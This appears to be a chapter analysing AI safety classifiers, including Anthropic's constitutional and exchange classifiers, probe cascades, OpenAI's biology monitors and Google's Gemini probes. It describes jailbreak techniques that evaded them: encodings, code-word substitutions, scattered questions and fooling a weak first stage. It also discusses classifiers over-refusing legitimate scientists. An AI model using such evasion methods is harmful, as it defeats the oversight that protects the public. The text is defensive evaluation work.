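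Safeguards that work differently can still fail on the same requests, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around one open model, optimising the prompts separately for each, and compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each safeguard. No two safeguards' failures overlapped clearly more than the successes of two runs of the same attack on the model without any safeguard. Among the pairs that did not include the guard classifier, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association between failures. Since each safeguard faced its own prompts, these overlaps are not the *ρ* in the formula, but they suggest that a team can mistake the difficulty of its test requests for a flaw that two classifiers share.

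Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often the full system would refuse harmless prompts. From the separate results, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran it.

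## Anthropic's change from separate filters to one that reads request and answer together

A weighted sum of two classifiers' scores can use only the information in those scores. Anthropic's first published classifier system had this limit because it scored the request and the answer separately. In January 2026, the company reported results for a replacement, a single exchange classifier that reads both.

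### The 2025 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on which kinds of content to block and allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks advice on obtaining, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, but allows questions about common medicines, household products and school chemistry.

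The team then used the rules to generate training data. A language model without refusal training wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. The team expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added ordinary questions from contractors. If a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting real attacks by hand. Including data generated from the rules about harmless content improved detection of attacks by more than 40% at fixed false-positive limits, probably because the classifiers learned to separate harmless questions from harmful ones more precisely.

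Anthropic trained the input classifier to block harmful questions and also attempts to agree on a code with the model or have it disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the request. The designers therefore already knew that an output classifier could not interpret some answers, and they relied on the input classifier to catch these attempts before the model answered.

After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as this estimate passed a cut-off. Because one high estimate was enough to end an answer, the training gradually shifted from evaluating each token's estimate to evaluating the highest estimate so far.

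When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user has already seen the first part. In a test with 10,000 attack prompts, the classifier reacted only after harmful information had appeared in 1.17% of cases. A software fault made this worse during human testing by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the team traced the result to the fault.

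### Two filters with one false-positive budget

The system blocked an exchange if either classifier fired. This is the either-signal rule from the worked example, so false positives from both classifiers counted toward the same limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within set limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

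Choosing the cut-offs together accounts for any overlap between the two classifiers' mistakes, which the formulas for independent signals ignore, because the team measured false positives for the complete system. But each classifier still decided alone, so a request just below the input cut-off had no effect on how the system judged the answer. A conditional threshold would have made the output check stricter in that case.

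In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 live conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the system describes this increase as not statistically significant. But filters can only add blocks, so the true increase must be above zero, and the small sample mainly leaves its size uncertain.

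Chemists would have noticed the filters far more than the average user. On 1,000 chemistry-related requests from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark, compared with 1.5% on easier exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones had learned too little to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

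An earlier prototype gives some idea of how much each filter contributed. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice. When the team ran a tenth of the participants' queries against different versions, 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. The classifiers used very strict cut-offs, and the comparison did not include the output classifier alone.

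Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak for the eight questions about chemical weapons. Successful methods included using encodings that got past the output classifier and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Both change how the answer reads, but the attacker still gets the same information.

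### Harm that neither filter could see

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes further testing that found two general weaknesses in the separate filters. An attacker can spread pieces of a harmful question through a lot of ordinary material and have the model put them together. Each part of the request then looks harmless, so the input classifier may let it through. An attacker can also get the model to write an answer whose meaning depends on the request. For instance, the answer might refer to chemicals by the names of food flavourings, so that it looks something like a recipe to the output classifier.

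An output classifier can learn to recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, without seeing the request. Other answers are harder to catch because, taken alone, they are indistinguishable from harmless text. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, part of the problem was that the system judged the request and the answer separately, while the attacks linked them.

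Disguising an answer makes the model less accurate, because it has to do two things at once. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of the hardest GPQA questions correctly. Under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. That many errors would be a serious problem for someone following weapons instructions. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Neither attack used a disguise that can be understood only by reading the request, so the figures don't show how much that kind would reduce accuracy.

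Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also looked for weaknesses in several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### Why better weights would not have helped

A small example shows why Anthropic could not have fixed this by weighting the two scores differently. Suppose there are two possible requests, A and B, and two possible answers, X and Y. All four combinations are equally common, and the harm depends entirely on the combination:

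| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | Harmful | Harmless |
| Request B | Harmless | Harmful |

Half of the exchanges with request A are harmful, and so are half of those with request B, answer X or answer Y. Each request or answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't by itself help the operator identify harmful exchanges. A calibrated input classifier gives A and B the same score, and a calibrated output classifier gives X and Y the same score, so any weighted sum of the two scores is the same for all four combinations.

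Scores that are not calibrated can't separate them either. Let *s* be the score of the request and *t* the score of the answer, each already multiplied by its weight. Then:

[*s*(A) + *t*(X)] + [*s*(B) + *t*(Y)] = [*s*(A) + *t*(Y)] + [*s*(B) + *t*(X)]

The left side adds up the totals of the two harmful exchanges, and the right side those of the two harmless ones. If a cut-off had both harmful totals above it and both harmless totals below it, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no such cut-off exists. Blocking an exchange when either signal is flagged doesn't work any better. A system that blocks every exchange containing request A or answer X stops one harmful exchange and both harmless ones, and lets the other harmful exchange through.

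The more flexible methods from the worked example, such as a conditional threshold or an extra input for the product of the two signals, could separate the combinations only if the classifiers scored A differently from B and X differently from Y. Separate training does not teach them to do this, because A is no more harmful than B and X is no more harmful than Y. The fusion rule therefore receives scores that do not distinguish the combinations.

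Real traffic is less extreme. Few harmless users ask for answers in code, so an odd request or a strangely worded answer is still weak evidence of harm, and the 2025 system did catch most attacks. The general formula shows what it lacked:

ln LR(request and answer) = ln LR(request) + ln LR(answer, given the request)

LR is the likelihood ratio. The last term compares how often this answer follows this particular request in harmful exchanges with how often it does in benign ones. An output classifier can estimate only how often the answer appears in each group overall. In the worked example of the biologists, knowing whether the input classifier had flagged the request was enough to correct the second ratio. For a disguised answer, the necessary fact may be a single line in a long document, which one number for the whole request cannot capture.

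### Reading the pair

An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer, so it can learn the last term directly. Anthropic's version first scores the request before there is an answer, as an input classifier does. It then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time together with the conversation so far. The system stores its computations on the earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

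The change needed no new training method. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so it let the classifier continue past the request into the answer. This gives the system another chance to catch a question scattered in pieces. When the model starts to put the pieces together, its output often resembles the codes that the input classifier had already learned to block. When an answer is disguised, the classifier has already processed the text that explains the disguise.

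An exchange classifier also reads the attacker's cover story, and a persuasive story might make a harmful answer look acceptable. A service could run a separate output classifier as a further safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions this option but tests the exchange classifier alone.

### The red-team comparison

Anthropic paid outside testers, or red-teamers, to attack both designs. The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one method that worked on all of them. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that got such answers to more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". Anthropic set both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that neither could look safer by refusing more.

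| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Methods that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a method, as reported by testers | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusal rate on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
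| Compute used by the classifiers | 100% | 150% |

The main measure of safety here is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which adjusts for the separate classifiers having faced about three times as many queries. It counts methods that worked, not harmful exchanges that got through, so it is not an evasion rate.

By this measure, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities. Anthropic states in its summary for general readers that the new classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half", but the counts are too small to establish that. The exchange classifier received about 25% of all the queries, so if the designs were equally good, it would have on average 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It had two. If each vulnerability had a 25% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, it would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time (exact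 test, one-sided *p* = 0.25). The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice it.

The test of the exchange classifier was too short to settle the question. It covered 226,000 queries, and the system it was compared with had 13 vulnerabilities. Even a single vulnerability in the exchange classifier would have given a *p* of about 0.11, so only a result of zero would have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05.

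Even these calculations are generous, because they treat vulnerabilities as independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a skilled tester who finds one method is more likely to find another. A few talented testers in one campaign could account for much of the difference. The rate also depends on how testers work, since those who automate their attempts send far more queries for each new idea, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries even if the classifier hasn't improved.

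The way Anthropic counted queries adds a smaller problem. It counted only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. Whose queries count therefore depends partly on the classifier being tested. A classifier that blocks less often can exclude more testers from the total, which can raise its vulnerability rate.

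### What else differed between the two tests

The designs also protected different models, with the separate classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. The paper argues that this matters little because the classifiers contribute most of the protection. The prototype results support that view, since safety training alone left a success rate of 14% and the classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But a more capable model may be better at following requests disguised in complicated ways, which would make it harder to guard. If so, the comparison understates the benefit of the exchange classifier.

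A difference in classifier size could bias the comparison the other way. The new design replaces the small model that read the answers with a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which accounts for the 50% increase in classifier compute. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, so some of the gain may come from the larger model and not from the added context. The comparison doesn't include an equally large output classifier, which would have separated the two effects.

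The time testers needed is weak further evidence for the exchange classifier. They took 100 hours to find the only universal method that beat it, almost four times the 27-hour average for the four that beat the separate classifiers. But the testers estimated these times themselves, and a single case is little evidence of what is typical. Universal methods were also almost as common per query, at one per 226,000 queries compared with one per 174,000 for the separate classifiers.

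Results from later systems are stronger evidence. The same paper tests two further designs that read the request and answer together and add a first check that uses less compute, in one case a probe. The three joint-reading designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers (one-sided *p* of about 0.045). However, the later designs also used newer classifiers, and Anthropic had by then replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. The pooled result makes it more likely that the newer systems are safer, but it can't show how much of that is due to joint reading. The stronger reason to prefer joint reading is still that some information exists only in the request and answer together.

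### Fewer refusals

The refusal rate on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Anthropic measured each rate in the first week after deployment. Some of the blocked users will have been attackers, so the exchange classifier blocked harmless queries at a rate of at most 0.038% of traffic.

Joint reading could plausibly reduce false positives, because the request can show that an alarming answer belongs to a harmless conversation. Anthropic also measured the rates in different weeks and on different models, whose users may have asked different questions. The change to an exchange classifier accounts for a halving at most, because Anthropic's newer version of the separate classifiers had already reached 0.073%. Comparing the new figure with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025 would overstate the effect of joint reading by suggesting a tenfold improvement.

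Anthropic has since used Claude, the model being guarded, to read the request and its answer together. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

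On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Blocking at that rate would turn away about 26 times as many people as the exchange classifier did, but the method runs after the reply and is used to select conversations for review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for any misuse that classifier missed.

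## Cascades at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the separate filters, and nearly all the answers it processed were harmless. A cascade avoids most of this work because its second stage, which needs more compute than the first, only processes exchanges that the first stage passes on, or *escalates*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published details of such systems, which differ mainly in what the first stage detects.

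### The arithmetic of a cascade

The simplest cascade blocks an exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage flags it. This is the both-signals rule from the worked example, except that the second classifier never runs on most of the traffic. The error rates multiply:

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *r*₁ and *f*₁ are the shares of harmful and benign exchanges that the first stage escalates, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ are the shares of escalated harmful and benign exchanges that the second stage flags.

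Recall can therefore never exceed *r*₁. If the first stage escalates 98 of 100 harmful exchanges, the other two get through however good the second stage is. Escalating a benign exchange only uses some extra compute, because the second stage can still clear it. So operators set the first cut-off low enough to escalate nearly all harmful exchanges and rely on the second stage to keep false positives down.

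Suppose the first stage also escalates 5% of benign exchanges, about 50,000 of the million, and the second stage is the output classifier from the worked example, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the stages err independently, the cascade flags 88 harmful exchanges and only 50 benign ones. The operator can then lower the second stage's cut-off until that stage flags 2% of the escalated benign exchanges, which brings false positives back to 1,000. With the same normal curves as before, the second stage catches 99% of the harmful exchanges it receives. The cascade then catches 97 of 100 harmful exchanges, seven more than the output classifier alone.

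This gain disappears if the two stages make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the first stage escalates every benign exchange that the second stage would wrongly flag. The cascade then has the same 1,000 false positives as the output classifier and slightly lower recall, so its only advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate that cost as follows:

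cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *f*₁ × *c*₂

The costs of running each stage once are *c*₁ and *c*₂. The formula uses the escalation rate for benign exchanges because harmful ones are too rare to affect the total. If the first stage costs 1 unit and the second 100, escalating 5% of traffic costs 6 units per exchange instead of 100. Halving the escalation rate would save another 2.5 units, but that isn't worth it if more attacks get through.

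Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also tested cascades that read only the prompt and looked for requests for help with biological weapons. A cascade with a probe as its first stage performed about as well as the largest classifier and cost less than a tenth as much to run. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. They think this was because the stages' errors were uncorrelated, so a lenient first stage removed many of the second stage's false positives and few of its correct flags.

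They warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers. An attacker who can get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence never has to get past the strong one. In the tests by Majhi and colleagues, most attacks from unfamiliar sources escaped this way. The red-teamers who supplied attacks for Anthropic's experiment had been trying to beat a different system, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in the probe.

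### Anthropic's first cascade

The first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. Anthropic set the smaller classifier's cut-off so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own red-teaming. It set the larger classifier's cut-off so that, running alone, that classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

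About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the large classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 0.43 units per exchange, with 0.33 for the first stage (77% of the total) and 0.10 for the second. A first stage of this size limits the savings, because compute would fall only to a third of the large classifier's even if nothing were escalated. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three in that reduction came from the updated second-stage classifier.

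### How the probe works

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe. As the guarded model processes each token, every layer produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a logit for that token. The model already computes the activations, so the probe takes almost no extra compute. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

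The activations for each token depend on all the text before it. A probe that runs while the model writes its answer therefore draws on both the request and the answer, and works as an exchange classifier.

Single tokens can produce misleadingly high scores. To keep one spike from blocking a harmless answer, Anthropic trains the probe on the average logit over 16 consecutive tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead:

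new average = *α* × latest logit + (1 − *α*) × old average

The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the average responds to new tokens. The system needs to store only one number between tokens, whereas a 16-token window would need 16. In tests, both shorter and much longer windows performed worse.

A second difficulty in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraphs and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraphs, even though they are harmless.

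Anthropic's solution is to weight the tokens unequally when it measures the probe's error. The weight of each position *t* depends on its smoothed logit *z*ₜ:

weight of position *t* = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / sum of exp(*z*/*τ*) over all positions

Anthropic sets the constant *τ* to 1, so the positions that the probe scores as most harmful count for nearly everything. For example, take an exchange with 100 positions. At 99 of them the smoothed logit is −4, a 2% probability of harm, and at one it is 4, or 98%. The training error, measured as cross-entropy, is then:

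| Label of the exchange | Error with equal weights | Error with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |

With equal weights, training would penalise the probe heavily for low scores on the harmless part of a harmful exchange, but hardly at all for a single false alarm in a harmless exchange, even though one flag is enough to stop an answer. Anthropic's weights make the first penalty small and the second large.

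Anthropic compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and almost as many as the one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when it read all the model's layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback for a service that scientists use.

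### Averaging the probe and the classifier

In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The cascade therefore uses the probe's score twice, first in deciding whether to escalate and again in deciding whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested reusing the score this way, because a cascade that discards it loses information.

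The weights sum to one, so the result is an average. Suppose harm and no harm are equally likely at first, and each score gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm. The average is also 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. If the scores were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. Averaging therefore treats the second score as mostly a repetition of the first.

The formula from the worked example gives two equally strong scores a weight of 1/(1 + *ρ*) each, where *ρ* is their correlation both among harmful exchanges and among benign ones. The weight is 1 for independent scores, 0.67 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.5 only when the scores are identical.

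Still, Anthropic's weights are not evidence that its two scores are redundant. Averaging the logits ranks exchanges in the same order as adding them, as in the worked example, so only the ratio of the weights matters when the company sets the cut-off by the share of traffic it flags. Nearly equal weights are appropriate for two equally strong scores, however correlated the scores are. The size of the weights would matter if Anthropic added other evidence to the score, such as the account's history. If the two scores are partly independent, their average understates their combined evidence, so the account's history would have too much influence.

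Anthropic measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the red-team exchanges. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than the one between the two separate classifiers. Consistent with this, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest improvement. The probe may detect different things because it uses the guarded model's internal processing, whereas the other classifiers start from the text.

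But the rank correlations can't serve as the *ρ* in the formula, because they reflect agreement on correct scores as well as shared mistakes, and they cover only jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers could make different mistakes on attacks and still falsely flag the same chemistry students.

For each pair of classifiers in this experiment, Anthropic picked the weights that let the fewest attacks succeed on the test set, then reported results on that same set, so they look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The bias is probably small, because Anthropic adjusted only one number for each pair, and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the combined system.

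A cascade could stop more of those fixed attacks than the Haiku-based classifier alone, while using a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, so this saving requires escalating only about 1% of traffic. The production system escalates over five times as much.

### Results of the production system

| | Single exchange classifier | First cascade | Production system |
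|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | None | Smaller classifier | Probe |
| Traffic that reaches the main classifier | 100% | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Compute, with separate filters at 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Red-team queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Refusal rate on production traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

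The clearest improvement is that the production system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Ignoring the probe's compute, escalating 5.5% of traffic uses 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade. This matches almost exactly the eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports between the two cascades. Escalating so little traffic accounts for a factor of about 18 in the overall reduction, and newer models and more efficient software account for the rest.

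The evidence for better security is much weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. None of their methods got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. But with only one vulnerability found, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the old separate filters' rate of 0.019. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the first cascade, a result at least this good would occur about half the time.

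Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses that other attackers find. No tester in the programme found a method that beat the first cascade on every question, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Refusals rose to 500 exchanges per million under the production system, compared with 380 for the single exchange classifier and 360 for the first cascade. Anthropic measured the new rate on live traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, with a different model from the earlier systems, so a change in what users asked may explain some of the increase. The probe's tendency to flag benign science may also explain some of it, in which case the extra refusals fall mainly on scientists.

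Even so, the second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges it receives. Of every million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000 and the system refuses 500. If the first stage blocked everything it flagged, the service would be unusable.

### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast first-stage classifier that checks whether content is related to biology, rather than whether it shows signs of harm. If the content is related to biology, a reasoning model decides whether the response falls into a prohibited category. The system checks user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer, so it can detect the topic at several points.

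The card reports the results for each tier:

| | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate prohibited content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose the first cut-off to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what the classifier escalates is not about biology, but the only downside is the extra compute.

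The product of the two recalls, 80%, does not estimate how much harmful content the whole system catches. The topic classifier's recall covers all kinds of biology, in data that resembled ordinary traffic. A detailed question about growing a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a garden. The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately hard and included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases labelled by biology experts. Its recall should be higher on easier attacks.

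OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same monitors protect GPT-5 and that OpenAI did not test them again for that model. It did check 60 successful jailbreaks from a public red-teaming competition and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. OpenAI attributed the other two to grading mistakes. This rate is higher than the 83.8% on the hard test, but that test specifically included attacks that had already beaten a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to details of the monitors that ordinary attackers lack, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

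Screening by topic helps against attackers because the first stage doesn't need to recognise new jailbreak techniques. If an attacker asks openly about a virus, the prompt will reach the reasoning monitor however clever the rest of it is. To avoid the monitor, an attacker has to hide the subject, for instance by replacing technical terms with code words, as testers did against Anthropic's filters.

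For biologists, however, the first stage offers almost no protection from false positives. Suppose that 20,000 of a million benign exchanges concern biology and that the reasoning monitor wrongly flags 1% of those it sees. The topic classifier escalates 19,200 of them, and the monitor flags 192. The false-positive rate is only about 0.02% across all users, but it is 0.96% for biologists, almost the same as with the monitor alone. A first stage that scores harm can clear many of a biologist's routine questions before they reach the monitor, whereas a topic classifier escalates nearly all of them, so whether they are flagged depends on the monitor alone.

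Across all traffic, the topic of biology has a high likelihood ratio, because nearly every request for help with a biological weapon involves biology and few other requests do. Among biologists the ratio is close to 1, because their harmless requests usually involve biology too. The first stage identifies the topic, which provides little evidence of why a biologist is asking.

Precision depends on the base rate, so the monitor's false-positive rate can't be calculated from precision alone. A precision of 64.7% means that the monitor flagged 46% of the permitted items if half of the test set was harmful, or 11% if only a fifth was. Both rates are much higher than the 1% in the example, but the test used difficult cases. The monitor should make far fewer mistakes on routine questions about cell biology.

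The precision figure also leaves out many legitimate users whom the system turns away. OpenAI prohibits detailed help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, but acknowledges that such help can serve vaccine and drug research. When the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's request for such help, the test counts the block as correct because the labels describe the content, not the user's purpose. By the usual definition, the block is a false positive. The cascade can't correct this because neither tier assesses purpose. OpenAI's main remedy is a separate programme that lets vetted researchers get detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons.

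Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions while testing ChatGPT Agent, and 25 of these were reports that it had been too cautious in safe conversations about biology. The testers were looking for dangerous answers, so the count doesn't show how often researchers meet unnecessary refusals. OpenAI says that its policy is deliberately conservative and that it accepts lower precision for higher recall.

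### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has put probes into production to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes are input classifiers because they read the model's activations only while it processes the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe also reads them while the model writes its answer.

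The second stage is a Gemini model with a written instruction to classify the prompt. Google's cascade also has two cut-offs instead of one. It clears a prompt with a probe score below the lower cut-off and flags one with a score above the upper cut-off. Only the uncertain prompts in between go to the second model. Recall therefore depends on three quantities:

recall = *a* + *m* × *r*

Here *a* is the share of harmful prompts above the upper cut-off, *m* is the share in the uncertain range, and *r* is the second model's recall on that range. The upper cut-off saves compute and lets the probe catch attacks that the second model would have missed, but it also prevents the second model from correcting the probe's most confident false positives.

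The two stages had different strengths. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Benign long conversations about security flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
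| Direct attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe made fewer mistakes on benign security questions and known jailbreaks, while Gemini Flash was better on attacks that develop gradually or are disguised as stories. A cascade benefits from such differences, and combining the two gave a lower overall error than either method alone when the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash. One setting matched or beat Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute. But the margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best escalation rate from the test results, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, though the saving in compute is much clearer.

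"Overall error" here is a weighted average, and the weights reflect a choice about who should bear the mistakes. A false flag on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much as one on a benign security question, and 10 times as much as a missed attack. This makes sense for a company whose users mostly ask about other things, but a system that does well on this average can still flag the security consultant's legitimate questions ten or more times as often as other people's.

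Google's tests also show that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines hardly changed the average. A probe that used the highest value of a running average, as in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, missed only 2%. However, it flagged 14% of long benign prompts, because a running average over hundreds of thousands of tokens can spike misleadingly at many points.

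The selected probe takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts. Anthropic's 16-token window serves a similar purpose, but Anthropic truncated conversations to 20,000 tokens when it compared probes and classifiers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether its probe would remain accurate on the much longer prompts that Google used.

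Determined attackers remain a problem for these systems. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

### A cascade that did worse than its second stage

A cascade can also perform worse than its second stage on both kinds of error. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can classify a request in two ways. A scoring component can give a probability of harm in about 8 milliseconds, or the model can act as a judge and write out a verdict, which takes longer. The cascade uses the score when it is clear and the judge when it is not.

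The test used 300 harmful and 210 benign requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection in which even the benign requests are worded like attacks:

| | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast score alone | 88.0% | 6.2% |
| Judge alone | 96.3% | 14.3% |
| Cascade | 93.0% | 15.2% |

The difference in false positives comes from only two requests and could easily be due to chance. The difference in recall is more reliable, because it also appeared on the full set of 2,000 harmful requests, where the judge caught 96.6% and the cascade 94.4%.

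The cut-offs explain much of this result. The cascade sent the judge only requests with scores from 0.3 to 0.7. Outside that range, it flagged anything above 0.2, so it flagged requests with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 without sending them to the judge. About 20 of the 210 benign requests fell into this gap, and they account for most of the cascade's 32 false positives. The judge might have cleared many of them.

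The cascade also cleared every request with a score below 0.2, including 4.5% of the harmful requests in the full set, whereas the judge alone missed only 3.4%. Even a perfect judge in the uncertain range could therefore not have raised the cascade's recall to that of the real judge alone. If the range had started at a lower score, the judge could have corrected both kinds of error, but it would have had to process more requests.

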